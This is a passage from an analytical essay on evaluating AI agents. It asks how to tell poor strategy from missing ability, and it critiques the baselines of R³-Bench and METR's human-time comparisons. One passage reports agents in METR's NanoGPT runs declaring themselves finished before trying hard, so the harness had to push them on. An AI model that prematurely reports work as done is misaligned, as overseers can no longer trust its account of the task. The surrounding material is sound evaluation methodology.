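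Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would be reliable, but reply that no current agent is close to that. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail the same tasks in every run while the other fails different tasks each time. A rerun suggests that the second agent's failures were avoidable, but not the first agent's.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land, shows how much this varies among recent models. Each model answered 226 questions three times. The last column below gives the share of each model's wrong answers that were on questions it got right in another run, calculated from the published counts.

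| Model | Right in all three runs | Right in one or two | Never right | Wrong answers on questions solved in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 38% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 17% |

GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Flash were right in all three runs on almost the same number of questions, but Luna was right at least once on 142 questions and Qwen on 97, so more of Qwen's failures look like missing ability. Three runs can only roughly separate missing ability from other causes of failure, because a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly will miss it three times in a row about half the time, and some of the mixed results may be lucky guesses.

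Mixed results also occur on problems that need almost no planning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average family score fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the family scores for succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

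Part of that drop would occur even if the model had no particular weakness, because a model with a 97% chance on each question would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so models fail more often on this exam than on easy questions in general. And a success on one variant in a family doesn't prove that the model could answer the one it missed, because the variant it got right may have been easier.

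Still, the exam is a useful comparison for agents because each question takes a single reply, so a model has no long run to pace and no tools to misuse. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. If a model usually counts the mugs correctly but sometimes miscounts them, and gains little from extra effort, its failures reflect an unreliable ability rather than poor strategy.

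### Telling a bad decision from an unreliable ability

When an agent solves a problem in some runs but not others, the failures suggest poor strategy if the successful and failed runs differ in a decision the agent made. Suppose the agent that has to find a program's password makes ten runs. In two, it writes a script to reverse the scrambling routine and finds the password. In the other eight, it guesses and fails. If the decision were unrelated to the outcome, there would be only a 1 in 45 chance of the two successes being the two runs in which it wrote the script.

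The agent may, however, write a script only in the runs where it has understood the routine. To find out, the evaluator can run the task ten more times with an instruction to write a script before guessing. If the agent now finds the password in eight runs, most of its earlier failures came from poor strategy. If it writes a script in all ten and still finds the password in only two, it lacked a reliable understanding of the routine and guessed for that reason.

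In another version, the agent writes a script in all ten original runs, and eight of the scripts contain an error. The successful and failed runs take the same approach, so the agent has the ability to reverse the routine but does it correctly only 20% of the time. It could have checked each result, because the program accepts or rejects any password the agent types in. If the agent had enough budget left for ten independent attempts at the script, testing each result would have raised its chance of success to 89%, and handing in the first one untested was also a strategic failure. On a task without such a check, the agent could not know which script was right, and 20% would be close to the limit of what it could do.

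## What the same model's record on single problems can establish

Repeated runs show how often an agent solves a task under one set of conditions. An evaluator can also compare a failure with a same-model baseline, a record of how the model does on the same problem under other conditions. Suppose a model solves a problem when working on it alone but fails when five other problems share the budget. The model has at least some ability to solve the problem, so an evaluator would first suspect that it divided the budget badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a benchmark.

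### Six problems, one budget

Wang and colleagues collected 300 problems each in competition mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. They divided each set into 50 contests of three easy problems, two medium and one hard. They judged difficulty by how much three reference models wrote when solving a problem without a budget. The model receives all six problems at once, in random order, and earns one point per correct answer. It gets no feedback during the contest on whether its answers are right.

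Without tools, the model's budget is a number of output tokens. With tools, the model works as an agent on a command line, and its budget is a number of actions that compute something, such as running a program or a test. Thinking, reading files and writing down answers don't count toward this budget.

To put all models under similar pressure, the researchers measured how much each one used per contest without a limit, then set its budget at 20% or 80% of that amount. The budgets therefore varied widely between models. For six programming problems without tools at the 20% level, Qwen3.7-Max had 25,500 tokens, while GPT-5.5, which ran with its thinking turned off, had 287.

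The same model also attempts each problem separately, with 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of what it naturally uses for a whole contest. Five runs at each level give a rough success curve for each problem.

An optimiser then looks for the split of the contest budget that would have solved the most problems. It assigns each problem one of the five levels or nothing, and tries all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. Let *q_p(ℓ)* be the share of runs that solved problem *p* at level *ℓ*, *b(ℓ)* the cost of that level and *B* the contest budget. Then

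Best split = max Σ q_p(ℓ_p), subject to Σ b(ℓ_p) ≤ B

Gap = best split − contest score

Gap ratio = gap / best split

In an invented contest with three problems and six units of budget, the model's solo runs might look like this:

| Problem | Success rate alone |
|---|---|
| A | 80% with one unit, 90% with four |
| B | 70% with two units |
| C | 60% with three units |

The best split gives one unit to A, two to B and three to C, for an expected 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 solutions. An agent that gives four units to A and two to B has an expected total of 1.6, so the gap is 0.5 and the gap ratio is 24%. The agent's mistake was to give A three extra units, which raised its chance of solving A by only 10 percentage points. Using those units on C would have given it a 60% chance of solving C.

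### The measured gaps

Wang and colleagues compare the best split with the contest score in 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and field. The best split scored higher in 71 of them. The exception was a tie for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools at a 20% budget. That budget amounted to one computing action, so the model had almost nothing to allocate. It still solved 4.46 of six problems on average, mostly by thinking.

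The results for programming with tools show how widely the gaps vary. Scores are problems solved out of six.

| Model | Contest, 20% budget | Best split | Gap ratio | Contest, 80% budget | Best split | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 47% | 4.10 | 5.53 | 26% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 6% | 4.72 | 5.46 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 48% | 4.06 | 5.06 | 20% |
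| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 67% | 1.38 | 3.56 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4% | 4.80 | 5.53 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 37% | 4.52 | 5.08 | 11% |

A model can have a low gap ratio and still score poorly. GPT-5.5 has the lowest ratio in the table at the 20% budget, but it solved fewer than two problems. A larger budget didn't always help. With tools, Hy-3 solved fewer mathematics and abstract reasoning problems with the 80% budget than with the 20% budget, so a shortage of actions cannot have been its main difficulty there.

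Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the gap ratio and a general index of model capability, and concluded that the benchmark measures something other tests do not. But they had index scores for only five models, too few to rule out even a strong relationship. In programming with tools, the more capable models tended to have smaller gap ratios, with rank correlations of −0.8 and −0.9 at the two budgets.

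### Comparison with an equal split

A simpler baseline gives every problem a sixth of the budget. Wang and colleagues report that this equal split beat some models' own allocation at the 80% budget without tools. They count three of six models in the abstract and introduction, but four in the results section, where they name DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their tables don't include the equal-split scores needed to tell which count is right.

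Both numbers come from solo runs, not from running an equal split. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of its 25 solo runs succeeded within a sixth of the contest budget. This criterion is generous, as pass@k is with a large *k*, because a model can easily succeed once in 25 runs on a problem it rarely solves.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) separates two quantities that such comparisons often mix. The first is the chance that at least one of several recorded answers is right, and the second is the best chance of being right for someone who must choose one option before seeing any answer. The equal-split count includes any success in the model's record, while the contest score averages over single attempts. A model can therefore score below the equal-split count even if a real equal split would do no better than the model's own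 allocation.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an equal split in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven models mathematics exams with one token budget for all the questions, then gave each question separately with an equal share of that budget. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With ten questions the two methods were about even, and with twenty all seven models did worse with the shared budget, by an average of 5.0 points. A six-problem contest is near the short end of that range, so it is doubtful that most models would do worse there than with an equal split. Fan and colleagues warn that separate prompts remove any interference between questions, so poor allocation may not explain all of the 5.0-point loss.

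### How luck raises the best split

The optimiser chooses a split after the solo runs are finished and is scored on those same runs, while an agent has to choose before it knows how any attempt will turn out. The best of 46,656 splits, picked in hindsight, should beat almost any agent, including one that allocates its budget well, so the optimiser's 71 wins out of 72 are weak evidence of bad allocation. The size of the gap in score is more informative, but luck inflates it.

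With five runs, a problem that the model solves half the time will show at least four successes 19% of the time. The optimiser can also choose between levels. If the true rate is 50% at each of three levels, at least one of them will show four or more successes 46% of the time. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, analyse the same bias in choosing between models. For *L* options with the same true success rate and *n* runs each, the best observed rate is on average

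(1/n) Σ [1 − F(g)^L], summed over g = 0, …, n − 1

where *F(g)* is the chance of *g* or fewer successes. For three options, five runs and a true rate of 50%, this comes to 68%. The budget will often stop the optimiser from taking the luckiest level of every problem, but it can also favour the problems that happened to go well.

In the invented contest, suppose problem C's true success rate with three units is 40%, and the measured 60% came from a lucky set of runs. The split expected to yield 2.1 solutions would then yield 1.9 on average. The gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gap ratio from 24% to 16%.

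The bias is noticeable even with more data. Fowler and colleagues found that it inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% with ten runs for each question and model. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers per question from two small models and worked out in hindsight how many should vote on each question. This appeared to add 14 percentage points for one model and 17 for the other. When Bahuguna chose the number of votes using half of the answers and scored it on the other half, the estimates fell by 2.2 and 2.6 points. A further check put the overstatement at 4 to 5 points. A benchmark with five runs per level is much more vulnerable to luck.

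Many of the published scores in *R³-Bench* seem to rest on even fewer runs. Wang and colleagues describe five runs of each contest, so an average over 50 contests should move in steps of 0.004. Yet 70 of the 72 contest scores are multiples of 0.02, the step size for a single run of each contest. With five runs, about 43 should be. Of the 72 best-split scores, 64 are also multiples of 0.02, as would happen if every success rate were 0% or 100%. If the optimiser did work from one run per level, a problem with a true success rate of 50% at each of three levels would have a seven in eight chance of being solved at least once, and the optimiser could then count it as certain to be solved.

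Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the best split is subject to the sampling error that comes from having five runs per level. They add that it isn't an upper bound, since a finer choice of levels might allow a better split. They describe the gap as a sign of possible improvement, with no guarantee that a real contest would achieve it. Counting each problem as using its whole level, even if a run finished early, also lowers the best split's result.

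However, some published figures cannot have come from that method of deducting from the budget. At a 20% budget, the smallest level takes up a quarter of the budget, so the optimiser can attempt at most four problems. Yet the best splits without tools include scores of 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics, and 4.06 for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.02 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in abstract reasoning. Such scores would be possible if the optimiser had deducted only what each run used, as one passage in the main text implies. It would then have favoured runs that happened to be short as well as successful.

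### Whether six problems together are harder

Besides having a different budget than in a solo run, a model in a contest has five other problems in its context, which might distract it however it spends its tokens. To check this, Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for a solution to only one, with the largest solo budget. Compared with solo runs, the models lost an average of 1.1 percentage points across 12 combinations of model, setting and field. The largest loss was 8.3 points, for Qwen3.7-Max in programming with tools, and in some combinations the models did better with the extra problems. Each combination had only 60 attempts, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

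This check makes it unlikely that the mere presence of other problems explains most of the gap. It doesn't test what happens when a model has to solve all six. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, with no shared limit on tokens. When eight models answered graduate-level science questions six at a time, their accuracy fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points and they used 61% fewer tokens per question. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points with six questions. With ten, it lost about 7 points on questions it had answered correctly in all three solo attempts.

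Across models and datasets, the number of thinking tokens per task shrank roughly as a power of the number of tasks *k*:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

The median *m* was −0.54, so a model's reasoning on each of six tasks is only about 38% as long as it would be if that task were given alone. Tasks that needed long reasoning were affected most. If the models in *R³-Bench* behave the same way, their natural use in a contest was already low, so a budget of 80% of that use is tighter than it seems.

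Thinking too little about every problem and spending the budget on the wrong problems can both be strategic failures. The gap ratio combines them, though dividing the budget better among problems would mainly fix the second.

### What happened to the missed problems

Wang and colleagues had ten people read 18,000 contest runs, one reader per run, and assign a main cause to each problem that the best split included but the model missed. At the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed a problem because they had spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95% of Hy-3's misses, 66% of GPT-5.5's, 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 42% of GLM-5.2's. Qwen3.7-Max most often reached the problem too late. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses had more varied causes, most often faulty final answers (27%) and misread tool output (24%).

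At the 80% budget, the most common cause of failure for four models was stopping after partial progress. It accounted for 67% of failures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 55% for GPT-5.5, and 38% each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. Wang and colleagues argue that both causes reflect allocation rather than a limit of ability, because the model had already solved these problems when given them one at a time.

That conclusion is too strong for problems that the model solves only sometimes. The best split can include a problem that the model solved in only one of five solo runs, and a model with that success rate will fail the problem in most contests, however much budget it receives. Wang and colleagues measure the loss on each problem as the solo success rate minus the contest success rate, with negative differences counted as zero, so chance alone produces losses. If a model solves a problem half the time both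 alone and in contests, five runs of each will show a loss of 12 percentage points on average.

In one of the paper's case studies, DeepSeek-Chat solved a programming problem with 173 tokens when given that problem alone. In a contest, it spent about 322 tokens on the same problem but misread the notation and submitted a wrong program. The problem had received enough budget, and the model finished the contest with more than two thirds of its budget unused, so a different split would not obviously have helped.

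### Changing the schedule or the order

Changing how a model spends its budget in a real contest gives more direct evidence, because the result doesn't depend on hindsight. Wang and colleagues imposed two schedules on three models with tools at the 20% budget. Under the first, the harness blocked a second computing action on any problem until every problem had received one. The second kept this rule and, once every problem had received an action, also limited rechecking of unchanged answers.

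| Model | Field | Actions allowed | Own schedule | One action each first | With limit on rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | Programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
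| GLM-5.2 | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Hy-3 | Mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Hy-3 | Programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| Hy-3 | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

At least one of the two schedules beat the model's own in six of the nine rows. Both helped every model in programming, but results in the other fields were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell from running a program whether more work is worthwhile, and that the signals in the other fields are weaker.

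The budgets suggest a simpler explanation. The mathematics and abstract reasoning agents had only two or three actions, too few to try all six problems, so only the programming agents could complete the schedule. The limit on rechecking could therefore never take effect in the other two domains. The two schedules still differ there by up to 0.40 problems, which must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

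The first schedule's gains in programming are all larger than that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.5 more problems per contest with the same number of actions, which closes about two thirds of its measured gap. In one contest, it had spent six of its seven actions on two problems and solved two of the six problems. With the second schedule, it used at least one action on every problem and solved four. At least for this model, many programming failures came from poor allocation. Hy-3's gain of 0.56 closes only about a quarter of its gap and is less certain.

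Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the problems were in random order and late ones were no harder on average. This shows that models favour early problems, but not that they could solve more in total, since moving one problem forward pushes another back.

Fan and colleagues solved this difficulty by giving the questions different point values. In one version of their exams, easy questions were worth the most points. A model that chose its questions well would start with those wherever they appeared. The two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek V4, mostly kept to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hard questions came first. They could evidently earn those points, because they did so with the same questions and the same budget when the easy questions came first. The other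 five models mostly scored about the same in either order.

### Building a better baseline

The simplest improvement is to choose the split with one set of runs and score it with another. Li and colleagues took this precaution when they selected questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and then measured its solo accuracy in new runs. A model with an 80% success rate would get three out of three about half the time. For *R³-Bench*, a single new run of each problem at its chosen level would be enough to estimate the score of the best split to within about a third of a problem per contest. That would take 300 runs for each model, field, setting and budget, compared with the 7,500 already needed for a model's solo record in one field and setting.

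New solo runs would remove the luck but not the difference between working on one problem and working on six. The evaluator should therefore also impose the best split in the contest. Suppose a model solves 1.3 problems in the invented contest with its own split, 1.8 with the best split imposed, and 2.1 in new solo runs with the same best split. Of the 0.8-problem shortfall, allocation accounts for 0.5 and working on the problems together accounts for 0.3.

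Even a baseline without luck or interference would use information that the agent lacks. Chen notes that a real decision-maker may be unable to match the best choice based on true success rates. In the invented contest, the agent cannot know at the start that three more units will add only 10 points on A. To show that it chose badly, an evaluator has to compare it with a method that also works without seeing the outcomes. *R³-Bench*'s rule of one action per problem is such a method. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) offers a more elaborate one, which predicts where extra tokens will help and gives none to questions where the expected gain is too small to justify them. Its improvement over giving every question an equal budget was largest when tokens were scarce, but it still fell short of an optimiser with hindsight.

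Another option is to test the agent's planning separately from its work. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) show a model a set of problems and a token budget based on what it used to solve each one separately. The model states which problems it would attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The researchers use its record on single problems to calculate what the plan would have earned, and place the result on a scale from a random plan to the best possible one. Scores fell substantially when they held the models to their stated allocations. Because the model never carries out the plan, interference between problems cannot affect the score. But the test leaves out whatever the model would have learned by starting work. The record also contains only one attempt per problem, so a good plan can lose points because of one unlucky run.

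## What human times and other solvers' successes can establish

A same-model baseline requires the model to have solved the problem under some conditions. If it never has, the evaluator can use only outside baselines: a reference solution, another model's success, a person's success or the time a person needed. These can show that the problem was fair, but they can't by themselves show why the agent failed.

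### Reference solutions and other models

A reference solution doesn't show how hard the answer is to find. METR (2026) interviewed two contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One record took about 40 hours of reading and experiments and ended in a fairly small change to the code. A language model given the code and the discussion around it estimated that the work took about seven hours. Another record took 25 hours, about 20 of which were spent on exploration that mostly failed. An agent might therefore be able to write the code for a solution but be unable to work out which change to make.

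Whoever wrote a reference solution may also know something that the instructions leave out. A stronger check is to have someone solve the task from the instructions alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, reports that people completed every task this way at least once.

Another model's success is more relevant evidence than a person's. If both models used the same harness and limits, it shows that the tools and budget were enough for some language model. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Part of that correlation must come from the wide range of tasks, because most of the models can do tasks that take a person a few seconds and few can do tasks that take eight hours. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether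 one model can do a particular hard task that another has done. A failure is most suspicious when a generally weaker model solves the same task reliably, and the evaluator should try a rescue test there first.

The other model may also have known the answer already. When METR started agents from an old NanoGPT record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added changes that people had published after that record. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in later records without saying where they came from, and METR could not tell whether it had remembered them. A model that did not remember those records would have had to discover the changes itself, so a lower score would not show that its strategy was worse.

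### What a person's time predicts

If a person solves a problem in three hours, the evaluator knows the problem is solvable, but not how many tokens this agent needs. AISI's power law gives a rough figure for tasks of that length, but people and agents use their time differently. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one go and have less to look up.

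Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things a language model seldom has to look up, such as how to set up port forwarding.

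The time a task takes people predicts agents' average success fairly well, but it predicts success on a single task much less well. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in every run, another third in no run and the rest in some runs. An agent might therefore always, sometimes or never solve a task that takes people two hours.

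For shorter tasks, human time can be even less useful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. It is therefore not much more surprising when an agent fails a two-minute task than when it fails a half-hour one.

### How METR times people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. For all but the shortest tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing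 faster than other participants.

METR rates the length of a task by the geometric mean of the *n* successful times:

t_task = (t₁ · t₂ · … · tₙ)^(1/n)

It uses this instead of an ordinary average because human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few attempts take far longer than the rest. In RE-Bench, participants instead had eight hours to get the best score they could on a research problem, and their average score was the score an agent had to reach.

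There is much less evidence for the ratings of the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but measured human times for only five. The other times are estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises these estimates. HCAST is METR's main collection of software tasks. The contributor reports that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version, and that both the contributor and the person who tested the task earned more if the tester reported more hours. Leaving out all the tasks with estimated times barely changed the overall trend in time horizons, but it would be unwise to rely on such an estimate to interpret a single failure on a long task.

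Prior familiarity greatly reduces human times. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue, which required adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully completed it in about 30 runs.

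The models' failure could suggest carelessness if we judge the issue by the maintainer's time, which makes it look trivial, but the failure is unsurprising given the contractor's time. Across all the issues, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. But contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools and struggled with the wider context of the code. Similar performance therefore doesn't mean that the agent and the person lacked the same thing.

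### People who did not finish

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its time ratings, partly because estimating how success rises with time would take many more attempts per task. It also found that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme contributed to these failures, because a contractor making slow progress could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task.

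Human failures are as ambiguous as an agent's. Kwa and colleagues concluded from the recordings that people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. They also calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task.

Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 5 hours, and the evaluator stops the other two at 8 hours. Those two attempts are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than 8 hours. The median time is 3 hours for the three who finished but 5 hours for all five, because both missing times are above 8 hours.

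An evaluator who wants to use all the attempts can fit a distribution of times by choosing the one that makes the observations most probable:

L = Π f(tᵢ) · Π [1 − F(cⱼ)]

Here *f(tᵢ)* is the probability density of finishing at time *tᵢ*, and 1 − *F(cⱼ)* is the probability of not having finished by the cutoff *cⱼ*. With a log-normal distribution, the five attempts give a typical time of about 5.7 hours, while METR's method, the geometric mean of the finishers' times, gives 3.1 hours. If the evaluator allows an agent a million tokens per hour of human work, the agent gets 3.1 million tokens instead of 5.7 million. An evaluator who sees the agent fail with the smaller budget might conclude that it lacks the ability when the budget was too small.

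Someone who leaves early provides much less information than someone who works until the cutoff. If one of the two unsuccessful people had quit after an hour, the median time for all five could be anywhere from 3 to 5 hours. Treating everyone who quits as a slow worker would overcorrect, because some of them would have finished quickly.

The task contributor gives an extreme example of what the cutoff can hide. One task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If the evaluator stops everyone at eight hours, the finishers on both tasks average 4.5 hours, but 78% of people finish the shorter task and only 7% finish the longer one. An evaluator should therefore report how many people failed and when they stopped, even if the time rating uses only the successes.

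These omissions matter less for trends than for individual tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing agents with the human success rate on tasks of the same length, instead of a fixed 50%, would measure progress better, despite the flaws in the human data. The comparison would also help readers avoid making too much of an agent's failure, because fewer than half of the human attempts succeed on many of METR's longer tasks. But people who quit for a better-paid task lower the human rate, so an agent could match it while being less able than the people.

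### Where the curves cross

A human time is one point on a curve. METR proposes comparing whole curves, with *s_A(x)* as the agent's score after spending *x* and *s_H(x)* as a person's. On most tasks so far, agents lead at low spending and people overtake them later, as they did in RE-Bench. METR calls the point at which the agent loses its lead the expenditure horizon:

x* = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

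This is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Six models started from a record of about 86 seconds, and each could spend up to about $10,000 on tokens and computing over five days. No group of people worked under the same conditions, so METR used the two interviews and a language model's judgements of past contributions to estimate the human effort required. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on the record, but their gains disappeared when METR measured them again. The two strongest models made real gains, and the table shows how their horizons depend on the assumed cost of human work.

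| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The crossing point is a poor measure of the agent's strategy because it depends so much on the price of human work. But the figures imply that GPT-5.5 had improved the record by about 0.92% after $2,300 and about 0.94% after $9,400, so it gained almost nothing from the last $7,000. It would have fallen behind anyone who was still making progress, whatever that person's hourly rate.

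The agents also had more computing power, with constant access to 32 GPUs, while the people mostly worked with one at a time. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, but METR left the people's modest computing costs out of the human estimate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the comparison omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so current agents may keep their lead for longer.

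### Why an agent falls behind

Some of the agents' behavior in the NanoGPT runs looks like poor use of effort. METR thinks the agents ran their experiments inefficiently. They also often declared that they were finished before they had tried very hard, so the harness pushed them to continue. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely by combining different values of the same few settings.

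METR's own explanation puts more weight on missing ability. It compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly finds the kinds of improvement it can reach and then runs out, while people can go on to find other kinds. This would explain why an agent that beats a person for $1,000 doesn't gain twice as much from two runs. METR expects a more efficient harness to make the same improvements cheaper without adding many new ones.

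Wasted effort can't be the whole explanation, because the human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the idea that worked improved the record by 3.1%, more than either of the best agents achieved. The agents' ideas were narrower. The speedrun's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas people more often changed the design of the model or the system around it.

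Yet GPT-5.5 also redesigned how training data is loaded, after studying the timings in its own logs. The maintainer liked this change best of all the agents' changes. GPT-5.5 could therefore find at least one improvement of the kind people make, but it spent most of its effort on settings. The evidence best fits both explanations being partly true, though one good idea is weak evidence that it could have found several more.

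An evaluator could test the apple-picking explanation by giving a fresh agent the first agent's best solution. If the first agent stalled only because it lost its way in a long run, the fresh one should make rapid progress. If both can find only the same kinds of improvement, the fresh agent should get stuck almost at once. The evaluator could also forbid changes to the settings in some runs. If the agent then finds other improvements, it had been spending its effort in the wrong place.

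### A comparison that would bear on strategy

Human data is useful here only if people and agents work under similar conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. Differences in instructions, tools, incentives, stopping rules and known budgets matter most for questions about strategy.

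METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools, although the participants in RE-Bench could also use AI. Incentives are harder to match. A contractor who abandons a difficult task after an hour can earn money on another one, while an agent in a test has nothing else to do. Quitting may be sensible for the contractor, so we can't use the time at which people quit to judge when the agent should quit.

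METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that suggests how to design the rest of the comparison. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. Because METR compared progress over time, it could measure how much sooner one group reached the same level, as well as which group was ahead at the end. The same design would work for comparing people without AI to agents without human help.

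In such a comparison, the evaluator could tell both groups that they have $1,200 for labour, tokens and experiments, and that only the best valid result at the end counts. Some people and some agents would instead get $300. Everyone would start from the same files, and the evaluator would save their work at regular spending intervals and score it afterwards. If the agents spent their first $300 in the same way under both budgets, they were probably not planning around the limit. That would matter only if the people's results showed that such planning helped. The evaluator would need more than a few people, because individual working times vary so much.

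Suppose the agents lead after $300, with a 10% improvement against the people's 4%, but finish at 12% against the people's 20%. To find out why, the evaluator could give fresh agents the files that people had produced after $600, along with the remaining $600. If these agents got close to 20%, they were able to do the later work, and the original agents fell behind because they had not found or not chosen the people's approach. Telling the original agents to abandon their first approach, without hinting at what to try instead, would help separate those two possibilities. If the fresh agents made no progress from the people's files, missing ability would be the more likely explanation.

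## Did the agent already have the answer when it failed?

An agent that fails a problem may have a correct solution in its files that it never submitted. To find these submission failures, an evaluator can save the agent's work after every step and grade each version with tests that the agent cannot see. The agent's files are better evidence of how close it came than a person's success, which shows only that the problem can be solved.

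McFadyen and colleagues found some of these failures by comparing an agent's submitted answers. Grading every step also catches correct versions that the agent wrote but never submitted.

### Replaying a run

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. They used two harnesses, SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The agent's answer to each issue is a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The benchmark's hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else.

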